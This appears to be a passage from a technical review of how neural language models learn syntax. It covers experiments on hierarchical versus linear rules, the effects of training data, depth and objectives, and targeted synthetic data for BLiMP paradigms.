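Large models could also use a heuristic that does not depend on word order. In "The cat that the dog chased meowed", a model could work out who chased whom from what it knows about dogs and cats. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) introduces CenterBench, a test of how much large models rely on such knowledge. It has 360 sentences with one to six nested relative clauses. Half describe plausible events, and the other half have the same structure but swap the verbs, so that a mailman might prescribe medicine. A model that used only the structure should do equally well on both.

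The researchers asked 9,720 questions about the sentences, such as who did what to whom, and tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also tested a reasoning version of each, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Without these steps, average accuracy fell from about 80% with one nested clause to between 24% and 52% with six, depending on the model. From three clauses onwards, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the difference grew with each further clause.

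Claude's results on the easiest questions, which ask what someone did or who did it, show the effect most clearly.

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% | 98% | 93% |
| 6 | 81% | 43% | 95% | 92% |

On six-clause sentences, without reasoning, Claude scored 38 points lower when the events were implausible. Large models can therefore get ordinary sentences right partly by using a heuristic, as small-corpus models can, and fail when a sentence is complex enough and the heuristic gives the wrong answer.

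Plausibility made almost no difference when the question described someone by their role, as in "What did the entity that was startled do?" On questions that required tracing the consequences of an action, the models did slightly worse on plausible sentences (15% correct) than on implausible ones (20%). The implausible sentences may also be harder to read for reasons unrelated to world knowledge. One contains the sequence "pedaled past whistled at taxied", in which it is hard to see where one verb ends and the next begins.

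Madhusudan and colleagues' comparison with people is too small to help. Only three volunteers read each sentence, and human accuracy on plausible sentences rose from 39% with three nested clauses to 72% with four. The team also did not test any small-corpus models, which generally cannot answer the kind of question it used. The large models it tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones.

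Sentences with several nested clauses are very rare in ordinary text, so even a huge corpus contains few examples. But a shortage of examples cannot fully explain Claude's errors. With reasoning switched on, it correctly answered 92% of the easiest questions about implausible sentences with six clauses, up from 43% without it. Claude had evidently learned much of what it needed to work out the structure, but often did not apply it when it had to answer without reasoning first.

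## Experiments with training data that fit two rules

Researchers seldom know which sentences in a large corpus distinguish a grammatical rule from a heuristic. If a model trained on ordinary text follows the rule, it may have learned it from a few such sentences, or it may have been biased towards it from the start. To separate these possibilities, researchers have run a series of experiments in which they train networks on artificial examples that fit the rule and the heuristic equally well, then test them on examples where the two give different answers. Because the training data don't favour either one, the test results show the network's inductive bias.

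### One question under two rules

Most of these experiments use data that McCoy, Frank and Linzen created for *Does Syntax Need to Grow on Trees?* (2020). A small artificial grammar generates statements, each with an explicit auxiliary, and the network must turn them into questions. The table shows the result of applying each rule to one training example and one test example.

| | Training example | Test example |
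|---|---|---|
| Statement | "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait" | "My walrus who doesn't sing does move" |
| Hierarchical rule: move the main clause's auxiliary | "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" | "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?" |
| Linear rule: move the first auxiliary | "Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?" | "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?" |

In the training example, "does" is both the first auxiliary and the auxiliary of the main clause, so both rules move it. In the test example, the relative clause "who doesn't sing" is part of the subject and comes before the main verb, so the first auxiliary is "doesn't". Moving it produces an ungrammatical question.

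None of the training questions has a relative clause in its subject. However, half of the 100,000 training examples only require the network to copy a statement, and some of these statements have such subjects. The network therefore gets practice copying these statements, but not turning them into questions.

Researchers usually score only the first word of the question. A model that follows the hierarchical rule scores 100% on the test and one that follows the linear rule scores 0%, while one that picks at random among "do", "does", "don't" and "doesn't" would score about 25%. A companion task, similar to the one Wilson and colleagues gave their T5 models, is to put past-tense sentences such as "My zebra behind the peacocks smiled" into the present tense.

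### Early results

McCoy and his co-authors tested recurrent networks, a family that includes LSTMs, and found that they tended to learn the linear rule. Only networks whose connections followed the correct phrase structure of each sentence consistently learned the hierarchical rule.

In early experiments, small transformers learned linear rules, which depend on word order, rather than syntactic ones. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (Petty and Frank, 2021) trained three-layer transformers ten times on each of four tasks. On question formation, the transformers were almost always right on ordinary test items, but where the two rules give different answers, their median accuracy on the first word was 0.03% and barely varied between runs. One type of recurrent network reached 32.9%. The transformers also followed linear rules when they changed tenses, inserted "not" or worked out whom a reflexive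 refers to. In sentences like "The boy by the king sees himself", they took "himself" to be the king.

Yedetore and colleagues (2023) then trained LSTMs and transformers on child-directed speech from the CHILDES database. These networks also generalised more in line with the linear rule than the hierarchical one.

Petty and Frank found no useful bias in the transformer design itself, so they concluded that transformers do well on grammar tests because of their huge training corpora. If they are right, a network might acquire a bias towards grammar from enough ordinary text and then apply it to new, ambiguous data.

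### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this with the 12 MiniBERTas, trained on 1 million to 1 billion words, and the public RoBERTa model, trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) to sort sentences into two classes.

The experiments paired four linguistic features with five surface features, which gave 20 tasks. The linguistic features were whether a sentence has an irregular past-tense verb, an adjective, a main verb ending in "-ing", or the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep" as opposed to "Sue is likely to sleep". The surface features were whether the sentence begins with "the", contains "the", has "the" before "a", exceeds a certain length, or is capitalized like a title. For each task, the two features always matched in the training data and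 always conflicted in the test data.

| Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" | Contains "the" | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase" | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Training: "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase" | No | No | 0 |
| Test: "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" | Yes | No | 1 |
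| Test: "These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children" | No | Yes | 0 |

The test sentences also came from different templates, so a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar sentence frame. Warstadt and colleagues measured each model's preference with a linguistic bias score, the Matthews correlation between its answers and the linguistically correct classes. A score of 1 means the model always used the linguistic feature, −1 that it always used the surface feature, and 0 that it had no preference. If the classes are equally common and a model gets 75% of each right, the score is 0.5.

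Two further experiments help interpret the score. The control tasks tested whether a model could use a feature at all by making it the only one that predicted the class. In the inoculation tasks, the team replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the ambiguous training data with disambiguating examples. A model with a weak surface bias should need fewer of these examples to switch away from the surface feature.

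Models with little pretraining passed the control tasks for linguistic features but still relied more on surface features when both kinds fit the training data. Models used linguistic features more as the amount of pretraining text grew, but only the model trained on about 30 billion words used them over surface features with some regularity. More pretraining generally reduced the number of disambiguating examples a model needed, and the 30-billion-word model needed few or none.

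This supports the idea that a small corpus may be enough to teach a model to recognise a grammatical feature but far too small to make the model rely on it. However, the public model's training text differed in kind as well as quantity, since it also included news, stories and other web pages. The tasks also measure which feature a model uses for new, arbitrary labels, whereas ordinary next-word training penalises a heuristic each time it gives the wrong word.

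### Why a model can represent a feature without using it

A very simple classifier can show the same behaviour. Suppose a pretrained network encodes a surface feature as 3s and a linguistic feature as l, where s and l are each +1 or −1. The surface feature is thus three times as strong. The classifier computes

score = w₁ · 3s + w₂ · l

and chooses the class by the sign of the score. In the ambiguous training data, s and l are always equal. If both weights start at zero, each training step changes them in proportion to the size of their inputs, so w₁ grows three times as fast as w₂. The score becomes proportional to 9s + l. On a test sentence where s = −l, this equals −8l, and the classifier follows the surface feature every time.

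In a control task, s has no relation to the class, so w₁ stays near zero while w₂ grows, and the classifier classifies every sentence correctly using l alone. It therefore passes the control task but fails the ambiguous one, even though the representation is the same in both.

The preference reverses only when the network encodes l more strongly than s. More pretraining could cause this if predicting words depends more on grammar as the network improves. Disambiguating examples instead produce repeated classification errors, which raise w₂ until it outweighs the surface feature. Fine-tuning RoBERTa is more complicated because it also changes the network beneath the classifier, but the strength of a feature probably matters there too. Catteau and colleagues' attention model, which learned stronger features from less data, behaved similarly.

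### Depth and the kind of text

Thirty billion words of pretraining may not be necessary if the text is simple. Mueller and Linzen (2023), in *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, pretrained versions of T5 on different kinds of text and then fine-tuned them on ambiguous questions. T5 has an encoder that processes the input and a decoder that writes the output. The table shows first-word scores on the decisive questions for a version with eight encoder layers and eight decoder layers.

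| Pretraining text | Words | First word correct |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to children (CHILDES) | 5 million | 73% |
| Wikipedia | 10 million | 46% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and CHILDES | 105 million | 20% |
| Web pages | 100 million | 67% |
| Web pages and CHILDES | 105 million | 60% |

Models trained on five million words of speech to children followed the hierarchical rule more often than models trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia or web text. Models trained on Wikipedia needed a billion words to get more than half the questions right, so the kind of text changed the amount needed by a factor of up to 200. Mueller and Linzen suggest that the smaller vocabulary and shorter, clearer sentences in speech to children make the structure easier to learn.

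Several details weaken this conclusion. Adding the CHILDES text to the larger corpora brought no benefit. The score for Wikipedia was lower with 100 million words than with 10 million. This may reflect chance differences between the pretrained models, since the repeated runs varied only the fine-tuning. Mueller and Linzen also chose the number of pretraining steps that gave the best results with CHILDES and used it for Wikipedia too. Nearly a fifth of the sentences in speech to children are main-clause questions, so CHILDES may simply offer more practice with questions.

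The advantage of child-oriented text also doesn't appear in every study. In PoSH-Bench, which used no fine-tuning, models trained on Wikipedia scored slightly higher on question formation than those trained on child-oriented text. Yedetore and colleagues, who also used CHILDES, found a preference for the linear rule. The network and training method evidently affect what a model learns from the same kind of text.

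Mueller and Linzen also compared T5 models of different shapes, all trained on about 34 billion words of web text. Adding layers improved accuracy most. In their regression, parameters added as extra layers raised accuracy about five times as much as parameters added by widening the internal representations. One explanation is that successive layers can combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases, so a shallow network has too few layers to finish the process. In the models trained on CHILDES, the score rose from 49% with two layers in each part to 73% with eight, but 16 layers brought no further gain.

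### Training long after the task looks finished

Early studies may have stopped training too soon. Researchers often use early stopping, which ends training when a model no longer improves on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data. If the data is ambiguous, researchers cannot tell from these examples whether the model is moving from the linear rule to the hierarchical one, because both rules give the correct answers.

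Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained ordinary transformers for 300,000 steps on the same question and tense tasks. The average score on decisive questions was below 40% when early stopping would have ended training, but close to 90% by the end. On the tense task, it rose from below 50% to nearly 80%. The team calls this delayed change structural grokking, a name taken from the earlier discovery of "grokking", in which networks trained on arithmetic can suddenly generalise long after memorising their training examples.

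Depth again mattered when Murty and colleagues trained networks of two to ten layers. They trained each depth with ten random seeds, which determine a network's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Most runs at an intermediate depth eventually passed 80%, while very shallow and very deep networks seldom or never did. The earlier failures had involved networks with one to three layers or with 12.

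They also measured how closely each network's internal computation resembled combining phrases step by step in a tree. Networks of the best depth scored highest, but even the networks that failed the test had internal trees fairly close to the correct ones. As in the experiments with RoBERTa, a network could contain useful grammatical information without applying it to the examples where the two rules give different answers.

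The improvement required no new text, so a lack of text cannot have been the only obstacle. But Murty and colleagues did not vary the size of the data set, so their experiments don't show whether the same delayed change would occur with less data.

### Predicting every word

The early failures and Murty's success also differed in training objective. The early networks learned to produce the question from the statement, while Murty's networks learned to predict every word of both sentences.

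In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five training objectives on English and German questions, passive sentences, tense changes and simple agreement. The example about the walrus and the waiting dogs has 21 tokens, including the full stop, the question mark and a marker that requests a question. Ordinary language modelling trains the network to predict all 21, while an output-only objective trains it to predict just the last ten. The other objectives trained the network to choose the right auxiliary from a list or fill in selected gaps.

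Nearly all the networks mastered the ordinary test items, but only language modelling led to high scores on the decisive items in all five tasks. Networks trained this way averaged about 76% on English questions, with some runs at 100% and others much lower. The closest alternative, a 12-layer network that read the statement in the same way but was trained only on the output, averaged 60%, with three of its five runs perfect. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not when trained only to produce the output, so the effect is not specific to transformers.

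Ahuja and colleagues then looked for both rules inside a single network by switching off selected attention heads without changing any other parameters. After 15,000 training steps, the complete network got 30% of the decisive questions right. One subset of its heads got 100% and another got 0%, though both handled ordinary questions almost perfectly. The team could find heads that implemented the linear rule from about step 6,000 and the hierarchical rule from about step 9,000, when the complete network still scored only 5%. Both subsets remained for most of training. The search used 100 decisive examples to select the hierarchical heads, but the same method found nothing in untrained networks, so the search probably did not create the rule.

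When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule to the original 100,000 ambiguous ones, the complete network learned that rule within a few thousand steps, and they could no longer find a subset of the network that followed the linear rule. Adding these examples therefore worked much faster and more reliably than long training on ambiguous data alone.

### When the hierarchical grammar is the simpler one

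If a learner has to make only one choice, such as which auxiliary to move, the hierarchical rule is longer to state than the heuristic. But a language model has to predict every word, and a grammar with reusable phrases may be the shorter way to describe whole sentences.

To test this idea, Ahuja and colleagues adapted Perfors and colleagues' Bayesian comparison of grammars to simple subject-verb agreement. They wrote a context-free grammar in which verbs agree with their subjects and a regular grammar in which verbs agree with the nearest noun. They compared the two on sentence types (patterns of word categories) that both allow. Like Perfors and colleagues, they also included a list of all the sentence types and a grammar that allows words in any order.

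The table gives the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities, so lower numbers are better and one unit is about 1.44 bits.

| Grammar | Cost of the grammar, 120 types | Cost of the data, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free (hierarchical) | 367 | 639 | 1,006 | 203 |
| Regular (nearest noun) | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 220 |
| List of all types | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 311 |
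| Any order | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | 172 |

With 120 sentence types, the hierarchical, context-free grammar takes 252 fewer units to state than the regular one and only 23 more to fit to the data. It needs 38 rules where the regular grammar needs 63, because it can use the same phrases in different positions. The context-free grammar is therefore the better choice even without disambiguating sentences. With 12 types, there is too little repeated structure to justify the length of either grammar, and a grammar that allows any order is best.

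The team trained transformers on 50,000 sentences from each set. Those trained on 120 types scored close to 100% on the decisive sentences. Those trained on 12 types scored about 50%, as expected of a learner that had not connected verbs with particular nouns. A network could also get the main verb right by making it agree with the first noun in the sentence, but this heuristic gets every verb right in only a third of the test sentences, much less often than the transformers trained on 120 types did.

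Both sets contained the same number of sentences, so quantity cannot explain the difference. Variety alone may not explain it either, because the more varied set also introduced relative clauses. The comparison covers only two data sets and shows a correlation between the best grammar and the network's behaviour. It does not establish that the transformer compares grammars or contains one.

### Which sentences favour which rule

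In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) studied the type of sentence separately from the number of different structures. They concentrated on centre-embedded sentences, in which one clause interrupts another, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In a right-branching sentence, such as "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the relative clause comes at the end, so the main subject stays next to its verb. Short word sequences are enough to predict the verb in right-branching sentences but are much less useful in centre-embedded ones.

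In the question task, centre-embedded statements can appear only among the copying examples, since turning one into a question would reveal that the hierarchical rule is correct. Without these statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule, even when the networks copied right-branching statements instead. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, most runs learned it. So a network can learn a rule for forming questions partly from copying statements.

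This extends the explanation based on text composition. Sentences that do not directly distinguish the two question rules can still make phrase structure useful for predicting words, so counting only the questions that do distinguish them would miss this contribution.

In the tense task, Qin and colleagues could vary the mixture while keeping the number of examples fixed. When 5% of the sentences were centre-embedded, most runs scored below chance on decisive right-branching sentences. By 50%, most runs succeeded on both types. Sentences whose main subject is also the subject of the relative clause, like the one about the keys, had a stronger effect than those where it is the object, as in "the keys that the bear uses".

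Next, they varied the number of distinct syntax trees among the centre-embedded copying examples. Two sentences have the same tree if they differ only in their words, as "My unicorn loves her rabbit" and "Your zebra eats some apples" do. Every training set contained 50,000 questions and 50,000 copying examples.

| Distinct trees | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Stable training, but no general rule |
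| 5 to 20 | Scores that often swing up and down during training |
| 50 or more | Stable use of the hierarchical rule |

Networks trained on a single tree applied the hierarchical rule to similar structures and guessed on very different ones. Adding more examples of the same structure with new words did not teach them a general rule. But variety did not always favour the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the copying examples were right-branching, greater variety in the remaining 1% made networks settle on the linear rule. The dominant sentence type influenced which rule they learned, and variety made them apply it more generally.

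### The same data, different outcomes

Qin and colleagues also found that networks trained on identical data could end up with opposite rules. They measured instability during training as the average change in score between successive checkpoints:

TV = (1/|T|) · Σₜ |Accₜ − Accₜ₋₁|

Here Accₜ is the score on decisive questions at checkpoint t, and |T| is the number of checkpoints. If the score keeps alternating between 20% and 80%, TV is 0.6. In the experiments on sentence mixtures, runs with a low TV ended with scores near either 0% or 100%. Mixed training data produced more unstable runs, but the instability didn't show in the scores on ordinary questions, which stayed perfect throughout.

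*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, studied this variation with 80 seeds per setting and twice as many training steps. The average score on decisive questions jumped from almost zero to about 80% when centre-embedded statements reached 10% of the copying examples. At that point, the runs fell into two groups, one scoring 0% and the other between 80% and 100%. Changing the data mixture changed the probability of learning the hierarchical rule, but some runs learned the linear rule even when all the copying examples were centre-embedded.

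Network size had a similar effect. With 90% centre-embedded statements, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, which suggests that they applied neither rule consistently. Six-layer networks were more likely to settle on one rule. Most reached 100%, but some settled on the wrong rule and fell to 0%.

Learning curves based on only a few runs can be misleading. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of learning a rule from a small corpus and a 70% chance from a larger one. If researchers train one model on each, the larger corpus will look worse 15% of the time (0.5 × 0.3), and the two will look the same half the time. Averaging helps only with enough runs, and a middling average can hide a split between complete success and complete failure.

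### Giving the network a stack

Changing the network can also strengthen the hierarchical bias. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) added a stack to transformers. A stack is a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. In "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", a network could store the main subject, store the relative clause on top of it, and remove the clause once it ends. The subject would then be on top again when the network reaches the main auxiliary.

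The training data contain no phrase structure, so the network must learn when to store and remove items. To allow this, DuSell and Cotterell used stacks whose operations have continuous weights, which ordinary training can adjust. Their nondeterministic version combines many possible sequences of operations, so the network does not have to commit to one analysis before the sentence is complete.

They trained networks with about 200,000 parameters until predictions on held-out data stopped improving. They checked the first word of each question and also calculated the probability that each network would produce the whole question correctly. The table shows averages over five runs.

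| Transformer | First word fits the hierarchical rule | Whole question fits the hierarchical rule | Whole question fits the linear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 0.5% | 11% |
| One nondeterministic stack layer | 73% | 32% | 2% |
| Two nondeterministic stack layers | 86% | 19% | 7% |

The stack raised the share of entirely correct questions from almost nothing to about a third, without extra text or very long training. This favours the explanation based on inductive bias. But the benefit varied between tasks. On the tense task, the best stack network still leaned slightly towards agreement with the nearest noun. On German questions, it got the first word right every time but the whole question right only 0.4% of the time.

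The ordinary transformer began most questions with the right auxiliary but hardly ever got the whole question right, which shows that the usual first-word score is easy to do well on. Many of the successes in earlier studies were measured by the first word or the main verb, so they may overstate how well the networks had learned the rule.

### From artificial sentences to ordinary text

The artificial tasks have a vocabulary of about 70 words and a handful of constructions. At roughly 20 tokens per example, the standard training set holds around 2 million tokens, and Ahuja's networks were trained on it for 24 passes. A network trained on ordinary text must learn tens of thousands of words and many facts at the same time, which leaves less of its capacity for any one rule. The artificial experiments show that variety, sentence type, training objective and training time can each change which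 rule a network learns, even when the number of examples stays the same. The quantities at which these changes occur are unlikely to be the same for networks trained on ordinary text.

A shortage of the right sentence types is a more plausible explanation for failures in small-corpus models than a shortage of distinct syntax trees. The threshold of 50 trees is far too low to explain them, since Perfors and colleagues found 2,336 distinct sentence patterns in the speech to a single child, and a BabyLM corpus must contain many more. Relative clauses occur in only 1.6% of the sentences in the BabyLM speech to children, and those that interrupt the main clause must be rarer still. In the artificial tense task, 5% was too little for most networks. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because ordinary language has other constructions that favor phrase structure.

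The effect of direct evidence also depends on its frequency. Ahuja's 10,000 added examples made up 9% of the training set, about 45 times the share of disambiguating questions in the PoSH-Bench corpora. Removing those questions from the corpora made no difference. In Warstadt's inoculation tasks, the share was 0.1% to 1%, which is closer to natural frequencies, and the number of examples a model needed depended on how much text it had already trained on. A model trained on a small corpus may therefore learn less from the same share of informative sentences than a large pretrained model.

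Of these findings, the benefit of very long training is the least certain to carry over to ordinary text. Early stopping missed most of the progress in Murty's experiments, and BabyLM models may well stop early by that standard. Extra epochs did not help Chang and colleagues' small-corpus models with filler-gap dependencies, but those runs were too short to rule out a later change. A network trained on ordinary text can also keep lowering its training error by memorising particular sentences, so it will not necessarily learn the rule first.

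## Changing the training text or the model while the amount of text stays fixed

If a network learns a hard construction after researchers change some of its training sentences or its design, without giving it more text, a shortage of total text cannot have been what held it back. A failed change does not show that the network needed more text, because the researchers may have picked the wrong change. Even when a change succeeds, ten times as much ordinary text might also have worked, by supplying more of the same useful sentences. The experiments with artificial sentences showed that such changes can matter. Most of the experiments below use 70 to 100 million words or tokens of ordinary text.

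### Paradigms that more text does not fix

In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on 100 million tokens of web text and picked the nine BLiMP paradigms on which it scored lowest, all below 50%. The table illustrates each paradigm with a sentence pair of the same type.

| Paradigm | Grammatical | Ungrammatical |
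|---|---|---|
| Scope of "only" | "Only the guests that Tom invited have ever complained" | "The guests that only Tom invited have ever complained" |
| "There" with "every" | "Every guest was there complaining" | "There was every guest complaining" |
| "What" with a distant gap | "Anna knew what the guests that annoyed Tom found" | "Anna knew that the guests that annoyed Tom found" |
| "Ever" in questions | "Has the guest ever complained?" | "The guest has ever complained" |
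| Reflexive after "it's" | "It's herself who Anna criticized" | "It's herself who criticized Anna" |
| Island in a subject clause | "Who did the boy's visiting Anna annoy?" | "Who did the boy's visiting annoy Anna?" |
| Echo question | "Anna has read which book?" | "Which has Anna read book?" |
| Question into two clauses | "Which books did Anna buy and Tom read?" | "Which did Anna buy books and Tom read?" |
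| Reflexive: c-command | "The actresses that met Alice hurt themselves" | "The actresses that met Alice hurt herself" |

"Ever" must appear in a question or with a word such as "only" in the right structural position. In the first pair, "only" is closer to "ever" in the ungrammatical sentence, so a model that relied on distance would choose that sentence.

Larger models trained on far more text also struggle with some of these paradigms. Renduchintala and Bhatia give scores for four of them.

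| Model | Training tokens | All of BLiMP | Scope of "only" | Reflexive after "it's" | "There" with "every" | Island in a subject clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 100 million | 74.8% | 20.9% | 37.2% | 23.4% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2, 124 million | 10 billion | 80.1% | 57.8% | 36.2% | 23.2% | 44.5% |
| SmolLM2, 135 million | Trillions | 80.0% | 44.0% | 33.7% | 33.5% | 45.4% |
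| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | Trillions | 81.5% | 63.2% | 53.6% | 38.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | About 15 trillion | 83.4% | 61.3% | 55.0% | 62.3% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | About 15 trillion | 84.2% | 63.8% | 49.6% | 57.6% | 49.9% |

The two GPT-2 models have the same design, so they give the cleanest comparison. Training on a hundred times as much text nearly tripled the score for "only", as the data-size explanation predicts, but left the scores for two of the other three paradigms unchanged and raised the third by just four points. Even the largest Llama 3 model scored at chance on two of the four paradigms. During training on 10 billion tokens, the GPT-2 model's score for reflexives after "it's" rose and then fell. One possible reason is that the model gradually learned that a verb usually follows "who", a pattern that favours the ungrammatical sentence.

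### Replacing 1% of the corpus

Renduchintala and Bhatia tested whether the corpus simply had too few sentences of these types by replacing 1% of it with synthetic text. A large language model wrote short documents in many genres, from legal notices to sports reports, each built around a few randomly chosen common words. Every document had to include a sentence that followed one paradigm's template. The million synthetic tokens contained about 3,000 such sentences. The researchers kept the same network, the total of 100 million tokens and the 20 epochs of training.

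In a control model, the synthetic 1% did not target any paradigm. The team also tried smaller amounts, the smallest containing about 30 sentences of the target type.

| Paradigm | Web text only | 1% untargeted | 0.01% targeted | 0.1% targeted | 1% targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of "only" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 41.9% | 31.0% | 69.4% |
| "There" with "every" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 13.2% | 25.2% | 51.8% |
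| "What" with a distant gap | 23.8% | 24.6% | 26.4% | 28.6% | 41.2% |
| "Ever" in questions | 30.8% | 25.2% | 38.1% | 35.1% | 44.2% |
| Reflexive after "it's" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 72.3% | 71.3% | 78.9% |
| Island in a subject clause | 40.4% | 31.3% | 40.5% | 43.9% | 52.2% |
| Echo question | 45.3% | 44.6% | 49.3% | 52.5% | 63.2% |
| Question into two clauses | 46.5% | 40.7% | 52.7% | 59.3% | 62.4% |
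| Reflexive: c-command | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.1% | 49.6% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine paradigms improved, and the average across all nine rose from 35% to 57%. On reflexives after "it's", a small GPT-2 with 3,000 well-chosen sentences beat the largest Llama 3 model by 29 points. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that too little data on these constructions is the main obstacle in the eight paradigms, and that the composition of the text may matter more than its quantity.

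The improvement was often modest in absolute terms. After the change, only four of the eight paradigms were clearly above chance. Another two were within about two points of chance, and the remaining two were still below it. The c-command paradigm stayed below chance at every dose.

Scores also varied widely between models for no obvious reason. Each targeted model serves as an extra control for the other eight paradigms, which gives ten untargeted models for each paradigm. The untargeted models scored between 17% and 45% on the scope of "only", so the 42% at the smallest dose may not be an effect of the added sentences. At the full dose, the targeted model beat all ten others in each of the eight improved paradigms. The margin was at least 24 points for "only", "there" and reflexives after "it's", but only 3 to 8 points for the other five. Side effects are even harder to interpret. For example,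 the score on a simpler test of "only" and "ever" rose from 55% to 97% in the model whose added sentences were echo questions.

### A rule or a template?

The synthetic sentences followed the same templates as the grammatical test sentences, so a model could have learned the template without the rule. Every synthetic sentence for reflexives after "it's" consisted of "It's", a reflexive, "who" or a similar word, a noun phrase and a verb, in that order. A model that learned to expect a noun phrase after "who" in this template would pass the test without connecting "herself" to "Anna". Thirty sentences, each repeated 20 times, raised the score from 37% to 72%. With so few sentences, the model more plausibly learned the template than a rule about what reflexives refer to.

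The c-command paradigm also supports this. In the eight paradigms that improved, the two sentences of a pair differ in word order or in one function word, so knowing the usual frame helps. In the c-command pairs, both sentences have the same frame, and the model has to match the reflexive to the right noun, which it did not learn to do from three thousand examples. It is also possible, as Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest, that the distance and the distractor noun make this paradigm harder and that it needs many more examples.

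In their detailed results, adding sentences with "what" and a distant gap raised the score for choosing "what" over "that" when there was a gap. When there was no gap and "that" was correct, the score fell from 97.5% to 92.4%, the lowest of all 11 models. The score for the same choice with a nearby gap did not improve (52.2% before and 51.9% after). A model that had learned to link "what" with a gap should have done at least as well as before on all three. This model seems at least partly to have become more likely to choose "what" in general.

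Some additional tests would help to separate a template from a rule:

- The model could choose between "It's herself who Anna criticized" and "It's himself who Anna criticized". Both fit the template, but only the first fits the rule.
- It could judge the same relation in a frame missing from the synthetic text, such as "Which picture of herself did Anna criticize?"
- Another model could train on the reversed sentences, such as "It's herself who criticized Anna". If it learned these just as easily, the first model's success would say little about English grammar.

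A single template is probably a poor way to teach a rule in any case. In *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026) trained small transformers to translate sentences into logical formulas. In one task, phrases like "the cake on the plate" were always objects during training but appeared as subjects in the test. The networks did better when the training data included more ways of building a noun phrase, and Moisio and colleagues argue that this structural variety matters separately from the number of examples. The synthetic documents varied widely in words and genres, but each set had only one target structure. Networks trained on a single syntax tree in Qin and colleagues' experiments also did not learn a general rule.

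The contrast with PoSH-Bench also makes sense if the models learned templates. If sentences average 20 tokens, the 3,000 target sentences were about 0.06% of the corpus. The natural questions that Yang and colleagues filtered out were more than three times as common, but removing them had no consistent effect. Natural sentences of a given type vary in form and do not match the test sentences.

### Learning a rare construction from common ones

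In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days", in which the singular article "a" goes with a plural noun. The 100-million-word BabyLM corpus contains 2,448 of these, or about 0.02% of its utterances. Misra and Mahowald trained transformers on the full corpus and on versions without these phrases, with three runs for each version. They replaced the removed text by repeating other text, which kept the total constant. As one of their controls, they also trained models on deliberately wrong sentences.

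The test had 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in the corpus. For each one, the model had to prefer the correct version to four faulty ones: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score adjusts for word frequency and length:

score(C) = (1/|C|) · log [p(C | earlier words) / p₀(C)]

Here C is the phrase, |C| is its length, p is the model's probability and p₀ is the probability from word frequencies alone.

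Models trained on the full corpus preferred the correct version to all four others about 70% of the time. Models trained without a single example of the construction still did so 47% of the time. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent coin tosses. But all four comparisons include the correct version, so a model that ranked the five versions at random would put it first 20% of the time. The 47% score is well above that too. Simple models that count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

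Other versions of the corpus kept the phrases but scrambled their word order. Models trained on the order "five beautiful a days" scored only 37% on new phrases in that order and about 43% on the correct English order, which they had never seen. Similar English phrases must therefore have helped the models learn the correct order. The search for the construction could have missed a few examples, so the team also scrambled 300 of the phrases and left the rest alone, which made almost no difference to the results.

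They then looked for the source of this knowledge by removing related constructions as well.

| What they removed | Example | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| The same phrase after a determiner such as "the" | "the usual forty dollars fine" | 15,781 |
| "A few", "a couple", "a dozen" and so on | "a few plums" | 55,373 |
| Plural measures treated as singular, including the row above | "6 months is a long time" | 62,744 |
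| Enough text to make numerals as common as adjectives after "a" | | 571,874 |
| Random utterances, as a control | | 571,874 |

When the corpus contained no direct examples of the construction, removing any of these except the phrases with "the" made the construction clearly less probable. Removing plural measures treated as singular lowered its probability by 36.5% on average. Removing random text had less effect, so the loss of text in general does not explain the drop. When the corpus still included the construction, removing related constructions mattered much less.

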